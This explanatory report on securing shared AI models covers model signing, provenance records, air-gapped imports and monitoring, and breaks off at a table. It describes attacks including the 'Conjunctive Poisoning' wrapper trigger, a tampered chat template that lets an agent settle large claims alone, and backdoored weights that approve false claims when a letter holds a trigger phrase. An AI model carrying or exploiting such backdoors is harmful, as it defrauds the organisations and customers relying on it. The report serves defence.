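| Who counted | When | What the number covers | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect AI | April 2025 | Models with at least one unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 |
| JFrog | March 2025 | Models with the label "suspicious" | over 28,000 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2024 | Malicious models found on Ant Group's mirror of the hub | 91 |
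| Düzgün | November 2026 | Malicious models found in a scan aimed at GGUF files | 5 |

The last two teams looked for different things and must have missed some malicious models, but their results suggest that the real number is far closer to hundreds than to tens of thousands. The flagged total also varies. For *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) took 16,977 flagged models from Protect AI's database in January 2026, about a third of the company's own total nine months earlier, probably because the two counts include different labels or kinds of issue.

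A flag can still help a recipient identify models that could run code when loaded, but it is not evidence that the publisher is dishonest.

### Known victims

Public reports describe many downloads but very few confirmed victims. HiddenLayer does not estimate how many people ran the fake privacy filter's script. TechRadar gives the number of pages in the game-cheat campaign but not the number of infected computers. Düzgün's five models had over 2,400 downloads, with no known infections. Unit 42 ran its takeovers as demonstrations, and JFrog found no victims of the fake Llama and Mistral models.

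The best-documented victim in these cases is Hugging Face itself, in the July 2026 intrusion. The company's system processed the malicious dataset automatically, and nobody there had chosen it because of a familiar name or a high position on a list.

The shortage of confirmed victims is weak evidence that few exist. Password stealers are designed to leave no visible sign, and someone whose account is broken into weeks later may not connect the break-in with a model they tried. Researchers can usually see the malicious repository but not the server that receives the stolen data. JFrog's finding is stronger than most because the data would have gone to Hugging Face, where JFrog could look for it, but it covers a campaign that lasted less than a day.

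## What do signatures and provenance records prove?

Before relying on the claims model, the insurer might want to establish four things:

- The files have not changed since somebody recorded their hashes.
- A named party vouched for them.
- Their maker produced them in a stated way, for instance from a particular base model and dataset.
- The model behaves well.

A signature can prove that the files are unchanged and that a named party vouched for them. A provenance record can support a claim about how the model was made, but its reliability depends on who gathered the facts. Neither can prove that the model behaves well.

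*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide by staff of Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and other companies in the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends treating every such record as a claim by its signer. The recipient first decides whose claims to accept, then checks the signature, and only then relies on the contents.

### Hash, list, sign, compare

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for signing models. The method uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The publisher signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the procedure:

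1. The publisher computes a hash of each file in the model's folder.
2. It lists the files with their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key, and stores the manifest and signature in a separate small file.
4. The recipient checks the signature with the public key. If the check fails, somebody has altered the manifest or the signature came from a different key.
5. The recipient computes the hashes of its own copies and compares them with the manifest.

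If H is the hash function and f₁ to fₙ are the publisher's files, the manifest and signature are

M = {(name₁, H(f₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(fₙ))}

σ = Sign(private key, M)

The recipient accepts its copies of the files if the signature on the list verifies with the signer's public key and the hash of each copy matches the hash listed for that file.

A single signature over the whole manifest prevents files from different versions from being mixed. If publishers signed each file separately, the recipient would have many signatures to check, and an attacker could combine the newest weights with a faulty template from an older release, because both would have valid signatures. Keeping the signature in a separate file lets the method work for any model format and leaves the model unaltered.

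The recipient still needs the right public key. OMS lets publishers sign with a company certificate, a bare key or a self-issued certificate, which anyone can create under any name. The insurer should therefore get the key from a source it already trusts, not from the folder it wants to check.

### One changed digit in a chat template

Suppose the claims model comes as three files, and its chat template includes an instruction to refer claims above £5,000 to a person. Somebody at the hub changes the 5 to a 9, which alters a single byte. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters; real ones typically have 64.

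| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the insurer's copy | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e | Yes |
| Configuration | 40ab | 40ab | Yes |
| Chat template | e92f | 13d8 | No |

The template's new hash does not match the old one in the manifest, so verification fails. The intruder could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the signature would no longer match the manifest.

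Now suppose the software company signed only the weights and the configuration, because its staff often adjust the template. The manifest lists those two files, and both match. A program that checks only the listed files never checks the template, so it accepts the model, and the insurer's agent starts settling £8,000 claims by itself.

A stricter program would refuse any folder containing a file not listed in the manifest, and CoSAI suggests that hubs could enforce such a rule. The program would also have refused the genuine release, so the software company would have found the gap before an attacker could use it. With GGUF, a publisher can't leave the template out of the manifest by mistake, because the weights and the template share one file and therefore one hash.

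### "Conjunctive Poisoning" and partial signing

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tests an attack on files that publishers often leave unsigned. The attacker leaves the model's weights alone and changes two other files: the wrapper, a program that prepares the model's input and formats its answers, and a settings file that the wrapper reads. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the settings file contains two hashes. When the wrapper runs, it checks the marker and its own text against the hashes and, if they match, alters the model's finished answer. Someone who inspects only the settings file sees the hashes but no readable trigger.

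The team tried this with 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini and other commercial ones, using harmless changes such as an added banner. The check in the wrapper always worked as designed. The altered text was visible in 90% to 100% of answers, depending on the model. Scores on six of seven test sets moved by less than two percentage points, so an accuracy test would not have given anyone reason to suspect a change.

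When the model was signed but the wrapper and settings were not, the altered text still appeared in 73% to 82% of answers. The signature probably did not cause that drop, since it covered neither of the changed files. The paper attributes such variation to formatting, filtering and the way the test software read the answers.

The paper argues that signing the whole release would block the attack, but does not measure whether it would. The argument is sound if the recipient insists on the original publisher's signature. But the paper's attacker is a developer who repackages a good model and uploads it again. That developer could sign the whole altered package under their own name, and a recipient who accepts any valid signature would accept it.

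This attack also needs a secret key on the machine that runs the wrapper, and an attacker who only uploads files would struggle to put one there. The result about partial signing doesn't depend on the key. The simple poisoned templates found in November 2026 needed no key, and a signature on the weights alone would not have detected them either.

As a further defence, the team built a program that compares the wrapper with an approved hash each time the model runs, and logs which version produced each answer. It added less than 0.5% to the running time. The comparison works only if the approved hash came from a clean copy.

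### Signing with an identity instead of a key

A publisher that signs with a long-lived private key has to protect it for years, and a thief who copies it can sign anything in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how this works for models:

1. The publisher, or the system that trains the model, proves its identity through an existing login service.
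2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The publisher signs the manifest, and Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public log. People can add to the log but can't change earlier entries without detection.
4. The publisher uploads the certificate and proof of the log entry with the model.

The recipient can verify the model's signature long after the certificate has expired, because the log entry is evidence that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

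To verify a model, the recipient must state whose identity it expects and which login service confirmed it. Otherwise the check would be of little use against impostors, since the account that published the false OpenAI privacy filter could have validly signed its files as itself. Stating the expected identity would also help protect the insurer when someone else takes over an abandoned name. A stranger who registers `claimsoft` on the hub can upload files there, but can't sign as the old company without also controlling the login it used.

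The log also helps publishers. Sigstore's developers want companies to monitor it for signatures they did not authorise, such as one on a model that a rogue employee released in the company's name. The log doesn't stop the employee from signing, so the company benefits only if someone monitors it.

### Records of how a model was made

A signature on a finished model provides no information about how the model was trained. Several kinds of record are meant to provide it, most of them borrowed from ordinary software.

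SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of graded requirements for building software securely. Its attestations record which source code and build system produced a package. For the claims model, an attestation could record the fine-tuning script and the machine that ran it.

With the in-toto framework, a project's owner specifies which steps should happen, in what order, and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of its inputs and outputs, and a recipient can check these records against the plan. If the plan for the claims model was to fine-tune, test and then quantise, the check would reveal a missing test or quantisation by someone unauthorised.

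An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its base model, datasets and software. If a dataset is found to be poisoned, an insurer can search its lists for models that used it. The list doesn't describe how the developer combined the components, and readers can't rely on its accuracy unless someone trustworthy has signed it.

Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid signature on any of these records shows only that a certain signer produced it and that nobody has changed it since. The signer may have lied or left out important facts. Kainan and Hershman, who work for JFrog, propose another record for software that AI agents write. A saved change to a program normally shows which lines are different, but not which model wrote them, what tools it used or whether a person reviewed the result. Their record would link each change to signed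 logs of the agent's sessions. Skills and agent settings, which agents increasingly write too, have the same gap. The paper describes a design and reports no results from using it.

One way to rely less on a signer's honesty is to have hardware observe the work. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, run each stage of a model's development inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the computer, which can produce signed evidence of the software it is running. Atlas hashes everything that enters and leaves a stage and signs a record of what happened. Each record also contains the hash of the record for the previous stage:

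record for quantisation → hash of the fine-tuning record → hash of the data-preparation record

If someone rewrites the data-preparation record, its hash no longer matches the one in the fine-tuning record. A recipient can follow the chain of records back as far as its rules require.

Spoczynski and colleagues fine-tuned two fairly small language models this way. Training took less than 8% longer, though they call these tests preliminary. They work at Intel, which makes the hardware that Atlas uses. They give a reasoned argument that Atlas is secure but do not report any attempts to break it. They also acknowledge that hardware evidence is less developed for graphics processors (GPUs), which are mainly what large models train on.

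### Which registry did it come from?

None of these records shows the route a file took to the recipient. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) deals with an attack called dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package in a public registry with the same name as one in a company's private registry, but a higher version number. Installation software that searches both registries may choose the attacker's package because it looks newer. In 2021 a researcher used this method successfully against Apple, Microsoft and more than 30 other organisations.

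McCann proposes that every registry sign each package it distributes, in addition to the publisher's signature. A company would record which registry it trusts for which package names, along with a fingerprint of that registry's key, and its software would refuse packages from anywhere else. None of the eight software ecosystems McCann compared had all the parts of this scheme. NuGet, which serves Microsoft's programming tools, came closest, but its registry signatures are optional.

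McCann, whose company builds the system, also gives a proof of its security:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ P(attacker changes the company's settings) × P(attacker has the registry's key)

The proof gives a probability of zero only because it assumes that nobody can steal the registry's key. The scheme would also not have stopped the attacks through abandoned names. In those attacks the malicious file came from Hugging Face, so Hugging Face's signature would have been valid.

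The table shows how far each kind of record supports the claims the insurer cares about.

| Record | Files unchanged | Named party vouched | Made in a stated way | Behaves well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OMS signature, with or without Sigstore | Yes, for files on the manifest | Yes | No | No |
| SLSA attestation | Yes, for the package whose hash it contains | Yes, the build system or its owner | Yes, if the signer is honest | No |
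| in-toto attestations | Yes, between recorded steps | Yes, for each step | Yes, if the signers are honest | No |
| AI bill of materials | Only with a signature and hashes | Only with a signature | Ingredients only | No |
| Atlas records | Yes | Yes | Yes, with evidence from hardware | No |
| Registry's signature | Yes | Yes, publisher and registry | No, but it shows who distributed it | No |

The last column still holds for signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test, which CoSAI also allows. Spoczynski and colleagues mention a system called Laminator in which trusted hardware produces such claims, so that a publisher can't simply invent a score. But a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one, so a signed record of a genuine score doesn't show that the model behaves well.

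### When someone changes the model after signing

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights, merging them with another model's or quantising them changes the hashes of the weight files, so the base publisher's signature no longer verifies. The insurer cannot tell from a failed check whether it has a legitimate derivative or a sabotaged copy.

Under CoSAI's approach, whoever changes a model becomes a producer and must sign the result. They should first verify the model they started from, then include its identity in their own record. The insurer could then trace the claims model from the quantiser to the software company and on to the base publisher. A merged model would need links to all its parents. If one party doesn't sign, the recipient can verify only the part of the chain after the gap.

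Adapters are different because they don't change the base model's files. The base publisher's signature stays valid and the adapter's author can sign the adapter, but both signatures can pass verification even if nobody has vouched for the combination.

A model calculates its output in successive stages called layers, and fine-tuning sometimes changes only some of them. Sentry, Gan and Ghodsi's system for checking models as they load, can hash each layer separately. A recipient could then confirm that the layers meant to stay unchanged still match the base model, and concentrate on the rest.

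Quantisation remains the hardest step to verify. The quantiser can sign the file and name the original, but Liu and Tsai found that makers' records leave out details others need to repeat the conversion. The insurer would have to trust the quantiser's account of the conversion, unless the work ran on hardware that produces evidence of what was done, as in Atlas.

### When the signer is dishonest or loses control

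A dishonest publisher can sign a harmful release, so a publisher's signature would have been valid on every version of postmark-mcp, including the one that copied users' emails.

A signature makes it harder for the publisher to deny responsibility. CoSAI expects recipients to trust a signer less after it makes a false claim, which gives established companies a reason to be careful. Losing that trust matters much less to a publisher who can quickly open a new account.

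Attackers can also get valid signatures by deceiving honest people or stealing from them. CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack as a warning that malicious software can carry a trusted company's signature. McCann cites the 2024 backdoor in xz-utils, a widely used compression tool, where signing gave no protection because attackers introduced the backdoor by manipulating people. Sigstore has no long-lived signing key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the publisher's login can request a new certificate.

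CoSAI notes that an insider could alter a model after training but before publication, and a signature made at publication would cover the altered version. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again on release.

### Withdrawing a signature

Suppose the software company discovers that its signed claims model has a backdoor. It can delete the model from the hub, but copies elsewhere will still pass verification because their files match the signature.

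A company that signed with a traditional certificate can ask the issuer to revoke it. Recipients who check the issuer's list of revoked certificates will then stop accepting it. Because this may also invalidate every other model signed with the same certificate, revocation suits a stolen key better than a single bad release.

Sigstore's certificates expire almost immediately, but verification is designed to ignore that expiry, so the recipient has to reject the bad model by some other means, such as a list of forbidden hashes. CoSAI's format makes such a list practical because a publisher can combine all the hashes in a manifest into a single hash that identifies the entire model. If an attacker had used the company's login, the public log would help investigators find everything signed with it.

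Signatures made before a key leaked are still good, so recipients need to know when a package was signed. McCann's registries publish when each of their keys was valid, and recipients compare that period with the date the registry accepted a package. But the registry writes that date itself, so a thief with an old key could presumably backdate a package, which would be harder if an independent log recorded the date.

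None of this helps recipients who don't hear about the withdrawal, and if a network has no outside connection, someone has to bring in that information.

### The cost of hashing very large models

Signing the manifest takes almost no time because the manifest is small. Hashing the model takes longer because the computer must read every byte. Gan and Ghodsi give a figure of up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which occupies about 6.4 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. As a rough estimate, hashing a 131-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1 from NVIDIA's model catalogue at the same rate would take about nine minutes.

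Downloading that model over a one-gigabit connection would take about 18 minutes, so a single nine-minute check on arrival adds a tolerable delay. Repeating the check before every start would be a nuisance, especially for a company that runs the model on many machines and often restarts them.

Much of the delay occurs because hashing usually processes a file from beginning to end. CoSAI recommends hashing different files at the same time and splitting extremely large files into portions. It also allows recipients to verify only the files they intend to load, which saves time when a repository offers the same weights in several formats. The insurer would then have to ensure that its software never opens an unverified file.

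Sentry hashes data on the GPU, which can work on thousands of blocks at once. It splits the data into blocks, hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. Gan and Ghodsi report that this is up to 269 times as fast as using an ordinary processor for models, and up to 180 times as fast for datasets. The approach also suits systems that load weights straight from storage into the GPU, bypassing the main processor that would normally compute the hash. It depends on the recipient's machine being secure, because an intruder there could switch off the check.

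### Who signs models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and calls NGC the first major model hub to do so. Signed models have a badge, and users can verify them with free software. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so the signature doesn't cover the period between training and release.

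The catalogue's signed models include a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but a user would need a signature or hash from Meta to confirm that the weights are the ones Meta released. NVIDIA also instructs users to download its public certificate from NGC's servers. An intruder who controlled those servers might be able to replace the certificate along with the models, so a cautious company would download the certificate once and keep it.

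Open hubs have been slower to adopt signing. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues) said that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face indicated whether an uploaded model matched what its maker had trained. In August 2026, *Conjunctive Poisoning* still described signing of complete releases as rare on open hubs. Publishers can sign their models without waiting for the hubs, because an OMS signature is an ordinary file they can upload with the model.

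Sigstore's developers have suggested that hubs could sign unsigned models on arrival. This would protect the files from then on but would not show who made them. A model uploaded with a stolen access token would get the hub's signature like any other.

Ordinary software offers some evidence about what encourages people to sign. Kalu, Chen and colleagues (*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, 2025) interviewed 17 security practitioners about Sigstore. The service recorded 46 million signatures in the 13 months after its public release in 2021. Earlier signing tools had a reputation for being hard to use, mainly because people had to create, protect and distribute their own keys. The interviews suggest that Sigstore relieves much of that burden. The remaining obstacles included fitting it into existing systems, privacy concerns and conditions within each organisation. Some parts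 of Sigstore also seemed readier for use than others.

The sample probably leans towards people who already favour signing. Kalu and colleagues recruited the first six participants from conference organisers who also helped run the in-toto project, and found the other 11 through recommendations and their own contacts. The study also concerns software packages, so it can't show whether people who train models face the same obstacles. Sigstore's developers hope to spare them the integration work by building signing into the training software, which would sign a model whenever a developer saved it.

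## Why do firewalls and air gaps not keep these compromises out?

A firewall sits between a company's network and the internet and allows or blocks each connection according to a set of rules. A defence that relies mainly on this boundary is called perimeter security. It works only if the company can detect hostile traffic at the boundary and trust whatever is already inside.

Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) reject the second assumption in *Zero Trust Architecture*, their guidance for NIST, the US standards agency. They point out that an attacker who gets past the perimeter can then move between machines unhindered. Many companies also no longer have one clear boundary, because they use remote offices, home workers and several cloud services. Rose and colleagues recommend zero trust, in which a company treats its own network as no safer than anybody else's and checks every request for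 data or a service.

A shared model also undermines the first assumption, because it arrives in traffic that the company asked for.

### How an approved download gets through

Suppose the insurer's firewall blocks every connection that an outsider starts and lets employees visit only approved websites, including Hugging Face. When an employee downloads the claims model, the firewall lets the file in because it comes from an approved site.

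The firewall usually can't read the file because the traffic is encrypted. Some companies send their traffic through a proxy, an intermediate computer that decrypts and inspects it. A proxy can recognise a known malicious program, but it has the same difficulties as any other scanner. A backdoor in the weights also looks like the billions of numbers around it.

Once the model is on an internal server, the insurer's other software trusts it as internal. Code in a pickle file runs with the permissions of whoever loads it, so it can reach systems that no outsider could connect to. A backdoor may do nothing for months, until a customer's letter contains the trigger phrase. The agent then approves the claim through the insurer's own payment system, using valid credentials. The firewall handled the download only when it first arrived, and it lets the letter through as ordinary customer mail.

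Published advice often concentrates on protecting the model. A RAND table lists 19 controls for model weights, most of which protect the weights from theft or unauthorised access. Two, listed under data integrity, involve verifying the weights, for instance with hashes and signatures. An insurer that imports a model from an unknown source must also protect its network from the weights.

### Carrying a model across an air gap

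The insurer could keep its most sensitive records on a network with no outside connection, but somebody would still have to bring in the models that network needs. Microsoft notes that the standard packages for running language models usually contain the program but not the weights, which the program downloads when it starts. An isolated network cannot download them, so it needs a separate way to import them.

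NVIDIA's *Air-Gap Deployment* describes one. A computer with internet access downloads the model, staff copy it across, and the isolated machine runs it from local storage with no outside access and no download credentials. Local AI Master's *Air-Gapped AI Deployment* adds a checking station on the isolated side. A full import then has five stages:

1. A staging computer with an internet connection downloads the model.
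2. Staff scan the files, check the signature and record the hashes.
3. Somebody carries the files across on a disc or drive.
4. An import station on the isolated side checks them again.
5. An internal registry stores the approved copy, and other machines load the model from there.

The staging computer is exposed to everything the air gap is meant to keep out. An intruder who controls it can change the model between the scan and the copy. The tools that staff use there also come from outside. For example, users download Cloudera's script for air-gapped imports from GitHub, so a careful company would check the script as well as the model.

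A team may also skip the checks. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but its air-gap guide includes no signature check or malware scan between download and transfer. The guide is meant as deployment instructions, not a security policy, but a team that followed only the guide would import the model unchecked.

### What the checks can catch

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026), part of the Australian government's security manual, tell staff to scan all manually imported data for malicious and active content, and to quarantine anything that fails until it is reviewed. Scanning suits pickle files and loading scripts, which contain code, but a backdoored safetensors file contains none and would pass.

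File size is another obstacle. OPSWAT, which sells products for checking such transfers, says that traditional tools inspect large, complex files such as disk images and software containers poorly or not at all. It suggests opening them in a separate, isolated area. Large models pose a similar problem, although size is only part of the reason a backdoor is hard to find.

New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), notes that converting data to another format can destroy most malicious active content. Converting a pickle model to safetensors has this effect, but it keeps any backdoor in the weights. The publisher's signature doesn't cover the converted file, so staff need to check the signature before converting the model and then sign the new file themselves.

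*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes much stricter rules for leading AI laboratories, intended to let them withstand the most capable state attackers by 2028 or 2029. It is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026, and is not binding.

Under the draft, all outside data first enters a staging area physically separate from the laboratory's internal systems. Automated detectors examine everything an AI model might read, including training data, prompts, code and configuration files. Flagged items go into quarantine, where people review either all of them or a sample large enough to test the detectors.

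Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors are not good enough to stop sophisticated attackers, and they list whether adequate detectors are possible as an open question. They also warn that hostile files may target the language models that laboratories use to review code. An import station that scanned files with a language model would have the same weakness.

### The disc, the drive and the registry

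The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for media* (2026) strongly encourage organisations to use write-once media, such as finalised discs, between networks with different levels of security. The isolated machine can't write to such a disc, so nobody can use the disc to carry secrets out. If staff use a rewritable drive instead, the isolated machine should have read-only access to it, and staff should wipe the drive after each transfer. The guidelines warn that read-only devices can fail and that attackers can take control of them.

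A standard recordable DVD holds 4.7 gigabytes, so the 131-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue would need 28, and many teams will probably use a drive instead. Neither medium makes a harmful model safe, and a courier could swap a write-once disc for another.

A company can avoid carrying media by installing a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. Australian Signals Directorate (2019) lists data diodes and content filters among the technologies for connecting isolated systems. A diode that points inwards prevents data from leaving, but it lets a malicious model in as easily as a good one. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns against treating such a connection as a single appliance that eliminates risk.

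At the import station, staff compare the hashes with those from the staging side, which reveals any change made in transit. The insurer should sign the list of hashes or send it separately. The comparison can't reveal changes an intruder made on the staging computer before staff calculated the hashes, so the station should also check the publisher's signature.

SUSE's instructions for air-gapped systems call for a private registry that mirrors the imported files. With the registry, staff don't have to repeat the import for every machine, but one mistake then reaches all of them. An employee with permission to write to the registry could also add a model that never went through the import station.

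In Diffusers, the last step could also bypass the safeguard against custom code until version 0.38.0, because isolated machines load models from local folders.

The Australian Signals Directorate's rules also require a log of every transfer. Ideally, it records who authorised the transfer, what moved, when, why, how, and where it came from or went. Staff must check part of the log at least once a month, or all of it for systems that hold secret material. Staff can't tell from the log that a model is harmful, but once they know, the log can help them find every copy.

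### Stuxnet

The best-known attack through removable media is probably Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Computerworld's *Don't trust USB freebie, ASD advises public servants* mentions Stuxnet in reporting the Australian Signals Directorate's warning that strangers might hand out infected USB drives as gifts at international events.

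Stuxnet could do its damage without an internet connection because the attackers had built the harmful behaviour into the program before it reached the plant. A backdoored model also needs no connection, only its trigger and some useful permissions. But Stuxnet was ordinary malicious code, so it shows that this route is dangerous, not that anyone has used it to deliver a harmful model.

### Checking signatures without a connection

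The import station can verify a publisher's signature offline. The manifest and signature can travel with the model, but the publisher's public key must arrive earlier or by another route.

Sigstore's method can also work offline if the station has a stored copy of Sigstore's public keys. But the station can't search the public log for later entries, so it can't detect whether someone has since signed another model without permission.

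When a publisher replaces its key, the station has to learn about the new one. The publisher can sign the new key with the old one, so that anyone who trusts the old key can accept the new one. This fails if the old key has been stolen, because the thief can use it to approve a key of their own. The insurer could then confirm the new key by telephone, using a number it already has, or require approval from several keys held by different people.

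An attacker might also arrange for the courier to deliver last year's list of withdrawn models instead of this month's. The old list has a valid signature, so the station accepts it and continues to allow a model that its publisher has since withdrawn. The insurer can prevent this by putting an expiry date on each list and refusing imports when the list is out of date. The station then needs an accurate clock, which it can't set from the internet.

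Keys can also be built into hardware. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to accept firmware, their built-in control software, only if the manufacturer has signed it. The chip checks the signature with a key the manufacturer installed during production. The check needs no network connection, and an intruder who controls the rest of the computer can't make the chip accept unsigned firmware. This protects the chip, but the insurer learns nothing from it about a model that runs on the chip.

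### Why warnings and repairs arrive late

Changing the model in an online service can be as simple as changing a setting. tianpan.co's *Air-Gapped LLM Blueprint* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, explains that the same change on an isolated network requires a signed release, another security review and a record of who handled the files. Staff must also move 10 to 400 gigabytes of weights. The post warns that a security department may refuse to approve the monthly updates a team has planned.

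Security warnings reach the isolated network by the same route. If the insurer imports files every 30 days, a warning issued at a random time takes 15 days on average, and up to 30, to be imported. The review adds to that delay. Hugging Face had disabled the five malicious GGUF models of November 2026 within about two days of the Mir2k account poisoning its templates. An isolated network that imported one of them during those two days, and imported nothing else for a month, might have kept it for four weeks after the hub disabled it.

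Patches reach isolated networks with the same delay. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Zafran reported the first two Diffusers flaws on 19 March 2026, and Hugging Face released the corrected version on 1 May. Users with an internet connection could install it that day, but those on isolated networks had to wait for their next import.

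Scanners also go out of date. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure from a company that sells an alternative to antivirus software, points out that antivirus programs need a channel for updates, which could be a security risk. An organisation can send updates in by disc or data diode without opening a two-way connection, but somebody has to check those files too.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest recording which version of a detector examined each file, so that staff can scan older files again when detectors improve. Without such a record, a model that passed in January may stay approved long after newer versions can detect the attack in it.

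Delaying imports can also help. Somebody exposed the poisoned templates within days, so an insurer that waited a month before importing any new model would probably have heard about them in time. The same wait would be harmful for a security patch or a withdrawal notice, so it makes sense to hold back new models but import corrections quickly, even though both normally go through the same import station.

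### What a closed exit prevents

Perimeters are much better at stopping the later stages of an attack if they also control outgoing connections. Many malicious models and scripts contain only the first stage and must fetch the rest from the internet, while others need to send stolen data back. A firewall with an outbound allow-list, which permits connections only to approved destinations, can block both.

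The table compares this with a full air gap, assuming that the harmful artefact is already inside and active.

| Compromise | What it does next | With an outbound allow-list | With an air gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake OpenAI privacy filter | Fetches a password stealer | Fails, unless the list includes the sites it uses | Fails |
| Adapter that steals a secret through DNS | Sends the secret out in an address lookup | Fails if the list also covers address lookups | The secret stays inside |
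| Fake Llama model made by an AI agent | Sends credentials to a Hugging Face repository | Succeeds if that computer may upload to Hugging Face | The credentials stay inside |
| postmark-mcp | Adds a hidden recipient to each email | Succeeds, because the email service is on the list | No email leaves |
| Claims model with a backdoor | Approves a false claim | Succeeds | Succeeds, if the claim reaches the model |

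As the fake Llama model and postmark-mcp show, an allow-list doesn't stop attackers who use the same services as their victims. An insurer that needs Hugging Face can reduce the problem by letting only its staging computer connect to the site and blocking uploads from it. An email tool has to send messages, so the insurer can't block them and would have to check the recipients as well.

Thiergart and colleagues add a physical limit on how fast data can leave the parts of a laboratory that hold its most valuable models. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, because

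time to steal a file = size of the file / maximum rate

At one megabit per second, a rate chosen only for illustration, copying out a 131-gigabyte model would take about 12 days, while a 50-kilobyte customer record would take less than half a second. The method therefore protects a laboratory's weights far better than an insurer's customer records. The draft notes that the method depends on the models being much larger than the data that has to cross the boundary for ordinary work.

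### Loading a model where it can do little harm

An insurer can first load an unfamiliar model on an isolated machine that has no passwords, customer data or connection to other systems. Any code in the model's files can then damage only that machine. Staff can watch for suspicious actions, such as an attempt to open a network connection, and wipe the machine afterwards.

A trial that shows nothing suspicious is weaker evidence about a model's behaviour, because the test may not include the trigger for harmful behaviour. The insurer can make the test more realistic by adding copies of its own tools that use invented data.

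When the model moves from the trial to a machine where it does real work, the insurer should apply least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. The claims model might read one claim at a time and recommend a decision, while a separate program checks the amount and makes the payment. A hidden instruction to copy the whole customer database would fail because the model can't open the database.

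Least privilege can limit the damage from a backdoor, but the model needs some access to be useful. If the insurer lets the agent settle claims of up to £5,000 by itself, an attacker who knows the trigger can submit 20 false claims and receive £100,000. A daily limit on the total would reduce the loss, but it would delay honest customers on busy days.

Thiergart and colleagues restrict code as well as access. In the areas that hold a laboratory's most valuable models, only code that somebody has tested and signed may run, and nobody may write and run code interactively. These rules would block an unapproved script inside a skill. They would also prevent much of what programming agents do, so the draft has AI models write and run experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the network. Even when all the code is approved, an attacker may be able to combine permitted operations to leak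 data that none of them would leak alone.

### Dividing the network

Segmentation splits a network into parts and controls the traffic between them, so that an intruder on one machine can't reach all the others. MITRE's *Zero Trust Architectures* (2021) describes splitting the network into very small parts and checking, encrypting and logging each transaction between them. A malicious model on the claims server would then have no route to, say, the payroll system.

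Agents make such divisions harder to keep. The insurer wants its agent to read claims, look up policies and send replies, so it has to open paths between three systems it might otherwise have kept separate. Someone who controls the agent can use the same paths. Running each task under a separate account helps, because the part that reads strangers' letters then doesn't need permission to send email.

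Building all this takes a long time. MITRE notes that a complete zero trust design requires products from several vendors to work together. Rose and colleagues expected most organisations to mix zero trust and perimeter defences while they gradually changed their systems. The insurer can start with the machines that load outside models, where separation probably helps most.

### Watching for unusual behaviour

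In July 2026, a malicious dataset led to code running inside Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's anomaly detection, which looks for unusual activity on internal machines, flagged the intrusion. The company closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models.

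Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig told Infosecurity Magazine that this kind of monitoring, not perimeter defences, caught the intrusion. Jeremy Powell of the log management company Sumo Logic stressed outbound controls, segmentation, careful handling of credentials and detection as fast as the attack. Both companies have a commercial interest in monitoring, but Hugging Face's own account supports the point about detection.

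Monitoring doesn't prevent the first harmful action, and an alert helps only if somebody responds. The intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

Anomaly detection also depends on harmful activity looking different from normal activity. A program that starts searching for passwords stands out on a server that normally only produces text. But when a claims model approves a false claim, it uses the same tools and permissions as it does for the hundreds of other claims it approves each day. To find the fault, the insurer would have to check the decisions themselves, for instance by having people review a random sample of approved claims. A small sample will probably miss the false claims if an attacker uses the trigger only a few times.

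Morin also advises companies to back up model weights as carefully as databases. A backup lets the insurer replace a model that an intruder has altered. If the model was already harmful when it arrived, the backup contains the same fault, and the insurer needs an older version or a different model.

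## Who checks shared models and plugins, and who is asked to?

Hugging Face shows scanners' warnings on a model's web page, but a developer whose program downloads the model by name may never look at that page again. Nguyen and colleagues measured how widely people use models with such warnings by searching GitHub and Hugging Face for the names of the 16,977 models they had taken from Protect AI's database.

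### Flagged models in public projects

| Where the name appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
| --- | --- | --- |
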